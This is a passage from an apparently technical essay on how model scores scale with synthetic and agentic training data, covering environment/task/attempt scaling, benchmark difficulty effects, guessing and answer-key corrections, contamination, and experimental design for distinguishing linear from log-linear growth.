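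For agents, "amount of data" can mean the number of environments, tasks or attempts. An agent makes 8,000 attempts in total with 100 environments, 10 tasks in each and 8 attempts at each task. It makes the same number with one environment, 1,000 tasks and 8 attempts at each, or with 10 environments, 10 tasks in each and 80 attempts at each task. A graph of scores against attempts would put all three datasets at the same point on the horizontal axis.

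### Environments, tasks and attempts

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the three quantities separately in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their main experiments trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. Each environment was a different version of the tool. For example, one version cleared variables between calls, another kept them, and a third cut off its output after 200 characters.

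They tested 8 to 256 environments, 320 to 10,240 tasks, and 1 to 32 attempts at each task-environment pair. Each range covers five doublings, and each larger set of environments or tasks contained the smaller ones. When they varied one quantity, they held the others at 256 environments, 10,240 tasks or 8 attempts.

They defined the loss as L = −log(success rate), which is zero for an agent that always succeeds, and fitted a power law with a floor:

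L = L_∞ + K·D^(−α),

where D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts. The exponent α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Ten times as many environments therefore removes about 61% of the loss above the floor, ten times as many tasks removes 45%, and ten times as many attempts removes 22%. The gains diminish even for environments, because going from 10 to 100 takes 90 new ones and the next tenfold increase takes 900. He and colleagues report the same order in 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and type of task.

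The design separates variety from the amount of training better than most. Every run in the environment and task experiments used 256,000 pairings, 8 attempts at each and 1,000 model updates, so adding environments did not add training. The number of visits to each environment instead fell from 32,000 to 1,000. Only the experiment on attempts used more training text as the quantity being varied grew. When the amount of text or computing was held fixed there too, the exponent for attempts fell to 0.07 or 0.08.

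The paper describes the 256,000 pairings as distinct, but this cannot be right for the smallest pools, because 8 environments and 10,240 tasks allow only 81,920. Those pools must have repeated some pairings, which may have lowered their scores and made the curve look steeper.

Extra tasks added almost nothing when there were few environments. This effect must be limited to pools of fewer than 64 environments, because with 64 environments and two attempts per pairing, the exponent for tasks was still 0.22. Developers who write thousands of tasks for a handful of environments can see performance flatten early, even if no two tasks are alike.

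### What counts as a new environment?

A generator can inflate the number of environments by changing only names or starting data. To prevent this, He and colleagues gave each environment a structural signature, a code computed from its tools, the layout of its stored data, the rules by which actions change that data, and the interface of its checking program. Environments with the same signature count as one. In the mathematics experiments, this reduced 2,048 generated environments to 256. The ratio was exactly eight to one in all four types of task, so it may reflect how the researchers sized their pools more than how often the generator repeats a structure.

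When only the random content changed and the signature stayed fixed, the exponent was 0.07, lower than for extra attempts. Ten times as much new content removed only about 15% of the reducible loss. The model learned little from these environments because, like the problem about Ryan's chewing gum, they were new only on the surface.

Structure also distinguished tasks better than wording did. Three annotators judged whether the two tasks in each of 500 pairs needed materially different skills or ways of using tools. A test that compared the types of tool call in reference solutions agreed with the majority 87.2% of the time, versus 80.4% for a test based on text embeddings.

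A new signature can still describe the same software repository, app or website with a different set of tools. He and colleagues call the repository, app or website a world, and tested whether new worlds help more than new structure. They kept the total at 64 environments while going from 64 variants of one world to 8 variants of each of 8 worlds. With one, two, four and eight repositories, the success rate at fixing software in unseen repositories was 18.0%, 22.4%, 25.2% and 26.1%. Adding worlds therefore helped more than losing variants hurt. The gains shrank with every doubling, though part of the slowdown may come from losing variants, which matters more when few are left.

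A joint fit to these results and similar ones for apps and websites gave exponents of 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structure. Ten times as many worlds would remove about 64% of the reducible loss, and ten times as much structural variety about 48%. The exponent for structure is close to the 0.24 to 0.27 for tasks, so the advantage of environments over tasks comes mainly from new worlds. Mathematics is an exception, because its exponent is 0.41 even though its environments are all versions of one Python tool and differ only in structure. The exponent for worlds is uncertain because the joint fit covers only one to eight worlds.

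Another experiment bears directly on the coverage model. He and colleagues listed the features that their generator could vary, then built a pool of 16 environments that contained every setting of every feature at least once. A second pool, of 48 environments, contained every pair of settings. Success was 27.8% with the first pool, 31.6% with the second and 34.5% with a sample of 256 environments. If one exposure to each setting were enough, the larger pools would not have helped, so agents were still learning from new combinations. But going from 48 to 256 environments added less than going from 16 to 48.

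### Do the raw scores support the exponents?

Before fitting any exponents, He and colleagues ran a smaller test on the mathematics problems to choose the values at which to hold each quantity constant. This test gives success rates for successive doublings.

| Quantity increased | Starting amount | Twice as much | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments, from 64 | 28.1% | 30.4% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
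| Tasks, from about 2,600 | 27.9% | 29.8% | 30.9% | 31.2% |
| Attempts, from 4 | 28.6% | 30.6% | 31.0% | 31.2% |

The curves for environments, tasks and attempts all flatten faster than logarithmic growth would, since each doubling adds less than the one before. The gains from an eightfold increase were similar, at 3.4 points for environments, 3.3 for tasks and 2.6 for attempts.

These scores do not fit the published exponents. When L and the number of environments are both plotted on logarithmic axes, the first row has slopes of about 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01. In the main experiment, He and colleagues report slopes of 0.36 to 0.44 between neighbouring sizes, without subtracting any floor. Slopes that steep would cut L more than fivefold between 4 and 256 environments. Because He and colleagues count any success rate below 1% as 1%, L cannot start above 4.6, and success with 256 environments would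 have to be at least 42%. It is 31.2% in the table and was 34.5% in the test with the sampled pool.

The exponents are therefore a poor guide to how much a developer would gain. He et al. make claims only about the exponents' order, not their exact values, but even the order of environments and tasks is barely visible in the table. Replacing variants with more worlds gives better evidence that variety helps, because the effect appears directly in the success rates.

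The researchers also tested the whole method, using results from smaller budgets and models to choose how to divide a larger budget for a 14-billion-parameter model. They forecast a success rate of 51.7% and measured 51.3%. Using the same budget mainly for attempts gave 42.9%, but that plan also used a small model, so variety may not account for the whole difference.

Even if environments have the steepest curve, they are not always the best purchase. In the same study, a synthetic environment cost $4.10 and a synthetic task $0.18. Where new structure and new tasks had similar exponents, He and colleagues recommend buying tasks.

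### Adding environments by the hundred

Other researchers have tested much larger numbers of environments, usually with less control over what else changed. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) built 1,978 environments around databases that an agent had collected from the web. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. The big jumps came within the first 500 environments and later gains shrank, whereas linear growth would have put three-quarters of the gain after that point. Half of the overall improvement came from one test, web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%.

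*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning for its curve, training Qwen3-4B on a larger model's attempts at tasks in up to 140 environments. The score rose most steeply over the first 20 environments and more slowly after that. On a test of tool use over several turns of conversation, the model scored 25.4% before training, about 32% after training on half of the environments, and 34.9% after training on all of them. Halving the environments also removed many of the attempts, so the curve doesn't separate the effect of more varied environments from the effect of more data. Similarity to the test mattered little, since training on the half of the environments most like the test environments gave nearly the same result as training on the half least like them.

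Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, came closer to isolating the effect of variety. They turned programming-contest problems into environments that can each generate unlimited reasoning problems and adjust the difficulty to the model. With a fixed training budget, scores rose as the number of environments grew from 8 to 2,739. The improvement came from new kinds of problem rather than a larger supply of fresh examples, since eight environments could generate as many new problems as training required.

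Training on too few environments can even make a model worse. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used a generator called Agent World Model to create imitation shops, banks and other services. Training on 10 environments made a 4-billion-parameter model much worse, probably because it learned habits that suited only those 10. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. However, each environment had at most 10 tasks, so the smallest pool also had few tasks.

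| Study | Environments | Sizes tested | Training budget held fixed? | Shape the researchers describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 8 to 256, later 4 to 384 | 6, later 8 | Yes | Power law with a floor |
| Dong and colleagues | 0 to 1,978 | 6 | Not stated | Rising, with smaller gains after 500 |
| Song and colleagues | 0 to 140 | At least 3 | No, data grew too | Steepest up to 20, then slower |
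| Xu and colleagues | 8 to 2,739 | 4 | Yes | "Incremental" gains |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 to 526 | 3 | Not stated | Steady improvement |

*daVinci-Env*, which also builds environments for agents, reports log-linear growth on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software bugs. The curves in the table could also be log-linear over part of their range. Diminishing returns rule out only linear growth, and "steady improvement" is compatible with both linear and logarithmic growth.

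Dong and colleagues also diversified tasks deliberately, by aiming new ones at an agent's weaknesses. After training the agent, they tested it on new tasks, had another agent diagnose its failures, and generated more tasks to address them. They did this twice with each of two agents. For their own 14-billion-parameter agent, the first round added 3.3, 2.5 and 6.8 points on three tests, and the second added 1.9, 0.9 and 1.8. The other agent, which started from Song and colleagues' model, also gained less from the second round on all three tests. Two rounds are too few to fit a curve, and the rounds may have differed in size. But Dong and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that gains slowed because the first round corrected common mistakes in unfamiliar environments and left mainly failures in long, complicated tasks. If so, returns can diminish even when the new tasks aren't redundant, because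 the remaining skills are harder to learn.

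## Could the benchmark be bending the curve?

When the skills a model still lacks are harder to learn, the effect on its score depends on how many benchmark questions require them. The same training data can therefore produce a straight curve on one benchmark and a bent curve on another.

Suppose a model's ability rises by one step with every tenfold increase in data, and the model answers a question correctly once its ability exceeds the question's difficulty. Its score is then the share of questions with a difficulty below its ability. The table shows how such a model would score on three tests.

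| Tenfold increases in data | Difficulties evenly spread | Most questions of middling difficulty | Half easy, half very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Growth is log-linear on the first test and follows an S-curve on the second. On the third, the score stays at 50% through three tenfold increases in data, and a developer would probably conclude that the data had stopped helping. For growth to be linear, each difficulty level would need ten times as many questions as the one before, because each level takes ten times as much data.

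### A steady gain that seems to accelerate

Real models move gradually from always failing a question to always solving it. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, describes this change using log-odds. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and negative below that. In the simplest version of the theory, the log-odds equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty.

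Take a test whose questions are all about equally hard, and a model whose log-odds rise by 1.5 with every tenfold increase in data.

| Training examples | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.0 | 26.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 2.0 | 88.1% |

On a logarithmic axis, the first three scores seem to accelerate, since one tenfold increase adds 5.8 points and the next adds 19.3. The kind of data has not changed, so a developer would be wrong to credit better data. Every tenfold increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.5, including the last, which adds fewer points than the one before it. On an ordinary axis, the curve flattens from the start, with the gain per thousand examples falling from 0.64 points to 0.21 and then 0.04.

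Linear growth at scores below 10% can be just as misleading, because it is weak evidence that growth will stay linear. If log-odds rise one-for-one with the natural logarithm of n, the odds are proportional to n, and the score follows the S-curve with k = 1, whose low scores are nearly proportional to n. Suppose 1,000 examples give a score of 1%. Then 2,000 give 2.0%, 4,000 give 3.9% and 8,000 give 7.5%, where a straight line would give 8%. On a test the size of GSM8K, that half-point gap is smaller than the standard error. But the straight line reaches 90% at 90,000 examples, where the curve is at 48%. The curve needs 891,000 examples to reach 90%.

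### How real benchmarks spread their questions

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks, then rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. In ten benchmarks, questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the range to be evenly spread. Eight had a gap of at least a tenth of the range with no questions in it. In the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 questions, the five largest gaps covered half the range.

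Sun and colleagues prove that a model can improve within such a gap without any change in its test score. This is a worst case, in which the model improves only on questions of one difficulty. In the formula they use to estimate difficulty, higher ability raises the log-odds of a correct answer equally on every question, so a gap would slow the score's growth without stopping it.

The spread of difficulty also determines how suddenly a score rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the score of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D as 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))). The slope α is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports narrow spreads for BoolQ, a reading test, and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, but a clear range from easy to hard questions in ARC-Challenge, a science test.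 The same training could therefore produce a sudden rise on HellaSwag and a gradual one on ARC-Challenge.

When questions vary in difficulty, the average failure rate can follow a power law even if the failure rate on each question falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows this for repeated attempts at a question, where one success is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, the same expression as in the coverage model. When p is 0.5 for every question, about 0.1% remain unsolved after ten attempts. When p varies evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten attempts. The overall curve follows a power law because a few very hard questions remain unsolved after many attempts. Attempts are not training examples, but the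 mathematics shows that a power law in an average score need not come from repetitive data.

### Guessing and wrong answer keys

A model that guesses at random gets 25% on a four-option test. If S is the raw score and g is the guessing rate, the score corrected for guessing is (S − g)/(1 − g). On QuALITY, the four-option test used for EntiGraph, the scores of 39.5% and 56.2% that Yang and colleagues report become about 19% and 42%. The raw score rose by about two-fifths, while the corrected score more than doubled.

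The correction multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor, so a linear or log-linear curve keeps its shape. It matters more for log-odds, which rise by 0.68 between the raw scores and 1.09 between the corrected ones. Guessing can also hide early progress. If the share of questions a model can answer without guessing doubles from 1% to 2%, its raw score rises only from 25.75% to 26.5%.

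Weak models do not always guess evenly among the answer options. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses ten very small models to estimate the guessing rate, and reports 29% on ARC-Easy and 21.5% on ARC-Challenge. Most questions in both benchmarks have four options, so even guessing would score about 25%.

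Errors in the answer key lower the highest score a model can reach. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and its measured log-odds cannot exceed about 2.9. Krajewski and colleagues added this ceiling to their formula as a fitted parameter and estimated it at 90.3% for PIQA, 91.2% for HellaSwag and 94.7% for LAMBADA. On PIQA, this cut the average error in forecasts for larger training runs from 1.5 points to 0.2. But the method also gave a ceiling of 51% for WebQS, where scores were still low, which the researchers consider unlikely to be correct. A fitted ceiling is credible only if inspecting the questions turns up about as many errors as it implies.

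Errors in the grading software can also distort the curve. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used grading program gave a score of only about 70% to the reference solutions for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A developer who trusted the program might have blamed the training data for a plateau caused by the grader. Running the reference solutions through the grader is a quick way to catch such errors.

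### Straight lines from copied questions

Synthetic data can also raise a score by reproducing test questions. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and each batch of synthetic data includes near copies of 20 that earlier batches did not copy. If the model learns to answer only those questions, its score rises linearly, by two percentage points per batch, until there are no new questions to copy. Rejecting repeats would help keep the growth linear, so the result could easily be mistaken for a benefit of deliberately diversifying the data.

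Such copies are hard to filter out. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for examples that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of contest problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

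They then measured the effect on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, by replacing 500 of 10,000 training examples with reworded versions of half the test questions. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test than the same models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. Since the benefit extends to questions without duplicates, deleting the duplicated questions from the test would not fully correct the score.

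The gains sometimes extend beyond one benchmark. Training on reworded MBPP questions also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%, which suggests that the model learned something general. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, reworded questions barely helped and sometimes hurt.

Copying does not always produce a straight line either. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 exact copies of the whole MATH test. Scores stayed near the baseline up to about ten copies, then jumped at around 100. The gains vanished when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Unlike the imagined generator, they copied every question equally often, so the models memorised all the questions at about the same stage.

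### Log-odds or minus log success rate?

Two transformations can straighten an S-shaped curve, but they assume different things about how it approaches its ceiling. Plotting log-odds against ln n assumes that the curve levels off in the mirror image of how it took off, so that it is steepest halfway up when n is on a logarithmic axis.

The alternative is minus the logarithm of the success rate, which He and colleagues used as their loss for agents. The usual formula is

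−ln S = A/n^α,

which gives a straight line when −ln S and n are both on logarithmic axes. Near the top, −ln S is almost equal to 1 − S, so the formula becomes a power-law approach to 100%. On a logarithmic axis the curve is steepest at 37%, then takes much longer to reach the ceiling than it took to leave the floor.

The choice of formula matters even when both match the same measurements. This table shows each formula fitted to scores of 7.6% at 10,000 examples and 26.9% at 100,000.

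| Training examples | Log-odds formula | Minus-log formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 62.2% | 51.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 88.1% | 71.1% |

Log-odds are the better choice when scores have risen well past the middle and the slowdown near the ceiling mirrors the initial rise. They also suit comparisons between tests of different difficulty, which is how Ho and colleagues use them. Minus log success rate suits tests where progress on the last questions is slow. Both require a correction for guessing and a good estimate of the ceiling, and both exaggerate noise when scores are near zero. On a 200-question test, going from one correct answer to two raises the log-odds by 0.7, nearly half the effect of a tenfold increase in data in the earlier example.

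### Do real scores follow these formulas?

Krajewski and colleagues tested the minus-log formula on 12 benchmarks with models of up to 17 billion parameters, using training compute in place of n. Scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag curved upwards at small compute budgets and flattened at large ones. The mix of web text, code and mathematics stayed the same throughout, so a change in the type of data did not cause the bend.

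When fitted to smaller runs, the formula predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its predictions missed by 2.0 points on average, though by 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, methods that first predict the loss and then convert it into a score had about three times the error of the formula, which predicts the score directly.

These runs enlarged the model and the dataset together. For data alone, a second formula is more relevant:

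−ln S = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If N stays fixed, the first term sets a ceiling that no amount of data can raise. With the constants fitted for ARC-Easy, a one-billion-parameter model would level off at about 66%, after adding back the effect of guessing. A plateau can therefore come from the size of the model as well as from the test or the data. The researchers did not test synthetic fine-tuning data, where the constants, and perhaps the formula, could differ.

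An earlier study, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), was much less encouraging. It reexamined 46 tasks from another group's experiments to see whether loss and score had a straight-line relation after a simple transformation. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, they fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much or showed no trend. Details of the test could change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments but improved smoothly in another, which used a different number of answer options.

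The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues count sudden jumps as unpredictable because an S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, and they chose popular benchmarks on which their models made clear progress. The 39% figure is therefore not the chance that a forecast will work on a typical benchmark, but a smooth formula still needs checking on each new test.

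Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, concluded that no simple formula fits every task and trained a neural network to predict the curves instead. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped formulas that convert loss into accuracy, even though the formulas were given the true future loss. But the network was also given accuracy from the first 20% of each run, which the formulas were not. A version given only those early scores, with no losses, still beat the formulas on nine of the ten main benchmarks, so much of the network's advantage may come from the early scores.

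## How can linear and log-linear growth be told apart?

Even on a test that does not bend the curve, scores from a narrow range of dataset sizes can fit both shapes. The shapes agree at the two ends of the range, so a developer has to look for the difference in between. Suppose the largest dataset is R times the size of the smallest, and a third has √R times as many examples as the smallest. For datasets of 1,000 and 100,000 examples, the third would have 10,000. If growth is log-linear, the score has made half of its rise by that point. If growth is linear, it has made only

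(√R − 1)/(R − 1) = 1/(1 + √R)

of the rise. The gap between the two is 17% of the rise for R = 4, 26% for R = 10 and 41% for R = 100.

The gap is widest slightly further along, at (R − 1)/ln R times the smallest size. This hardly matters over a fourfold range. Over a hundredfold range, if only one intermediate run is possible, the best size is about 21 times the smallest dataset, where the gap is 46% of the rise.

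### A linear claim from three points

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-GENESIS*, report a "linear scaling property" for agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen. They had a language model write 969 small web apps that imitate real services inside WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Each app is built for one task, such as ordering a beef burger without onions, and includes code that checks whether the agent succeeded. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 240, 480 or all 969 environments and tested it on 149 others. The success rate rose at each step, and they suggest that generating more environments would continue the trend.

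The number of environments spans only a fourfold range, from 240 to 969. If success rose by ten points over that range, linear growth would put 3.3 of those points before 480 environments, and log-linear growth would put 5.0 there. The difference is 1.7 points, or two to three of the 149 tasks, while the standard error of a single score is about 4.1 points. The actual rise over that range was probably less than ten points. The model solved 38.9% of the test tasks before this training and 49.0% after training on all 969 environments, a gain of 10.1 points, and the first 240 environments presumably supplied some of it.

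The steady rise is also weak evidence, because three scores would come out in ascending order one time in six even if dataset size made no difference. Cao and colleagues also had a vision-language model judge success, and those scores rose too, but both measures cover the same 149 tasks. About 17% of all the environments they generated, including those for testing, never passed the automatic checks but were kept anyway.

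Whether growth is linear or log-linear matters for the proposal to generate more environments. With a ten-point rise over the measured range, reaching 90% success would take about 4,000 environments if growth is linear and about 300,000 if it is log-linear.

### Reducing the error

A score varies by chance because the test contains only some of the possible questions, the model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and another training run would produce a slightly different model.

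Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a larger population. A score s on n questions then has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). For the difference between models A and B, the standard error is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·r·SE_A·SE_B),

where r is the correlation between their results, question by question. If the models answer different questions, r is zero. If they answer the same ones, r is usually positive, because both tend to fail the hard questions and pass the easy ones. This is a paired comparison. It costs nothing extra, but it requires keeping the result for every question instead of only the average.

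Averaging over repeated attempts reduces the error further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two typical models that score about 50% on HumanEval, which has 164 questions. The standard error of their difference is about 6 points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 or 2 with both pairing and averaging over many attempts. The paper also compares two training runs that began from the same model. The measured difference was 1.7 standard errors with pairing alone, and 3.5 after averaging each run's results over five consecutive saved versions of the model.

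Lowering the temperature makes answers less random and takes less compute than repeated attempts, but it can increase the variance that repeated attempts cannot remove. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gets the questions above 50% right and the rest wrong. Miller calculates that this triples the variance that repeated attempts cannot remove.

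Related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when he accounted for the grouping. The same problem affects QuALITY, which has about 17 questions per text, so the usual formula probably understates the standard error of the EntiGraph scores.

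Adding more questions or more attempts cannot correct for a lucky training run. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. On one question-answering test, these models differed more often than the choice of questions could explain, while on HellaSwag they differed less often. A developer therefore has to repeat the training to find out how much the seed matters.

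### What would have settled the claim?

A developer can test for a straight line by comparing the middle score with the value on the line between the outer two scores. If all the models attempt the same tasks, much of the effect of task difficulty cancels out.

The table below estimates the standard error of the comparison for two sets of sizes, both with 149 test tasks. The estimates assume that success rates are spread evenly from task to task, as in one of Miller's examples. They also assume that the choice of tasks contributes a sixth as much error as the randomness in answers, as Wang found for the two related training runs. Finally, they assume that repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about the middle of the range in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

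| | 240, 480 and 969 environments | 10, 97 and 969 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the shapes, for a ten-point rise | 1.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Standard error with different tasks for each model | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| With the same tasks | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| With the same tasks, three training runs and ten attempts per task | 1.1 | 1.2 |

With the original sizes, even the most careful version leaves a gap of only 1.5 standard errors, compared with 3.4 for the wider range. Cao and colleagues could have covered the wider range without new environments by drawing the smaller sets from the 969 they already had.

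Adding test tasks is a slower method. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 970 questions, though the variances and correlation he assumes give about 730. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting 1.7 points takes about three times as many.

### Designing the experiment

A good experiment uses five or more training set sizes that cover at least a hundredfold range and are spaced by roughly equal factors, such as 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples. The developer trains at least three models at each size and sets aside the results for the largest size until the curves have been fitted to the others.

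The datasets should be nested, so that each contains all the smaller ones. Otherwise, a score might rise because the larger dataset happened to receive better examples. But nesting also makes an unusual small set part of every larger one. He and colleagues checked for this by drawing three separate random subsets at each size, and success rates differed by at most 0.8 points. They also checked that the larger pools weren't easier. Before training, the model solved between 18% and 20% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, whatever the size of the pool. Their procedure is a good template because it used nested pools, three runs per setting and ranges that they eventually widened to between 48-fold and 128-fold. However, their exponents fit poorly with their raw success rates, and they did not compare linear with log-linear growth.

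When a generator is designed to fill gaps in the dataset, the growth curve can depend on how the smaller training sets are chosen. The first 10,000 examples may be common material and the last 10,000 rare material. A random tenth of the finished dataset contains both, so random subsets show how performance changes when a developer discards finished data. To measure how performance changes as generation continues, the developer needs to take examples in the order they were generated. If the examples are independent random draws, the two methods are equivalent.

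The developer also has to decide how long to train at each size. If the number of passes is fixed, larger datasets also bring more training: eight passes over 1,000 examples process 8,000 examples, while eight passes over 100,000 process 800,000. Some of the gain may therefore come from the additional updates, as it probably did in Guo and colleagues' study.

The alternative is to fix the number of training steps. But if every run processes 800,000 examples, the model makes 800 passes over the smallest dataset and eight over the largest. It may then memorise the smallest dataset and score badly, which exaggerates the early gains and makes the curve look more bent. If the fixed number of steps is low, the model may be undertrained on the largest dataset, which makes the curve level off too soon.

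Neither choice is right for every purpose, so researchers should state which one they used. Training on the smallest and largest datasets both ways shows how much the choice matters. A developer with enough computing power can instead find the best number of passes for each dataset size, using questions kept separate from the final test. The curve then shows the best score available from each amount of data, which is usually what data buyers want to know.

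### Comparing forecasts instead of fits

Linear and log-linear curves can both fit the same few scores closely, so a close fit is poor evidence for either. Suppose a model scores 20%, 23% and 26% after training on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, which is exactly log-linear. The best straight line through these points is still within 0.7 points of each score and accounts for 96% of the variation. At 8,000 examples, though, the line predicts 33.9% and the log-linear formula predicts 29%. Measuring the score at 8,000 examples would distinguish the two shapes far better than any statistic computed from the first three points.

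The developer should therefore fit each formula to the scores from the smaller datasets, forecast the score for the largest, and only then look at the measured result. The linear and log-linear formulas each have two adjustable constants, so they are equally flexible. A power law that levels off at a ceiling has three and can closely match either of them over a limited range. It will often fit the early points best, and only a forecast can show whether the third constant captured a real trend or just noise.

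One forecast can succeed by luck. With five sizes, the developer can also fit the first three and forecast the fourth, then fit the first four and forecast the fifth. The developer can tell the shapes apart only if the difference between the two formulas' errors is clearly larger than the variation between repeated training runs. The difference in Guo and colleagues' forecasts was not, so their data can't establish whether growth is linear or log-linear.

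### Is repetition the cause?

A log-linear curve does not show why growth slows. To test whether repetition is responsible, the developer can count the distinct items in each dataset and plot the score against that count instead of the number of examples.

The equal-bands example from the coverage model shows the ideal result.

| Random draws | Distinct items | Items seen exactly once | Chance that the next draw is new | Score |
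|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 288 | 100 | 10% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 518 | 100 | 1% | 38% |
| 100,000 | 748 | 100 | 0.1% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 979 | 100 | 0.01% | 71% |

The score is log-linear in the number of draws but linear in the number of distinct items, rising about 7 points per 100 items. If real scores also become linear when plotted against distinct items, repetition is probably the cause of the curve. If they still curve, either later items are less useful than earlier ones or the test itself is causing the curve. The closest published example of this second outcome is the logarithmic relation that Jung and colleagues found between performance and their diversity measure.

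The count depends on what the developer treats as one item. He et al. recounted their largest pool of 10,240 tasks under several definitions and found as few as 6,120 distinct tasks, but the exponent for tasks stayed between 0.24 and 0.26 under every definition. Repeated tasks therefore explain very little of the flattening in that experiment. As in the coverage model, repeats bend a curve only if their share rises as the dataset grows.

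The developer might also choose whichever definition makes the line straightest. To avoid this, they should choose the definition before looking at the scores, then test it on data from a second generator. If the number of distinct items is what matters, models trained on datasets with the same number should score about the same, whichever generator produced the data and however many repeats it contains.

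### Estimating how much is left

The last two numerical columns before the score in that table come from a rule named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next example will contain a new item:

chance of a new item ≈ items seen exactly once / number of draws.

If 10,000 draws include 3,000 items that occur once each, the estimated chance that the next draw will be new is 30%. A draw's item is missing from the rest of the dataset only if it occurred exactly once, so 3,000 of the 10,000 draws would have been new to a dataset made of the other 9,999.

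In the coverage model with equally weighted items, the slope of the score curve is proportional to this chance. Linear growth requires the chance to stay constant, so the number of items seen once has to grow in proportion to the dataset. In log-linear growth, that number stays the same as the dataset grows, as in the table. A developer can therefore look for this warning sign before training any models, by checking whether the number of items seen once is still rising.

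The rule has several limits:

- It needs the dataset as it was before anyone removed duplicates. Afterwards every item occurs once, and the estimate is a meaningless 100%.
- It assumes independent draws. For steered generation, the developer should instead record what share of each new batch is new.
- It counts mistakes and irrelevant material as new items. A generator that invents a different false fact every time will appear inexhaustible.

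When exact items are hard to define, similarity between texts can give a rougher estimate. Kazdan and colleagues take a sample of N examples and measure how similar each one's embedding is to its nearest neighbour's. They compare the average, M, with two reference values: M_0, the average in a sample with almost no repeats, and M_1, the typical similarity between two texts with the same meaning. The share of examples that have a match in the sample is then

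q = (M − M_0)/(M_1 − M_0),

and the effective number of distinct meanings is (N − 1)/(−ln(1 − q)). For example, if N is 10,000, M is 0.70, M_0 is 0.60 and M_1 is 0.95, then q is about 29% and the source has about 30,000 meanings.

In their experiments with exact copies, loss forecasts based on this estimate were off by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.77% for forecasts based on the true number of documents. Rewordings are harder because M_1 has to come from known examples, such as translations. The formula also treats all meanings as about equally common. They define the effective number as 1 divided by the chance that two random draws match, which gives common meanings most of the weight. In the equal-bands example, that number is only about 200, although the list has about 1,380 items. The estimate is useful for detecting heavy repetition, but it can badly understate how many rare items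 remain.

### Confirming the cause by changing the data

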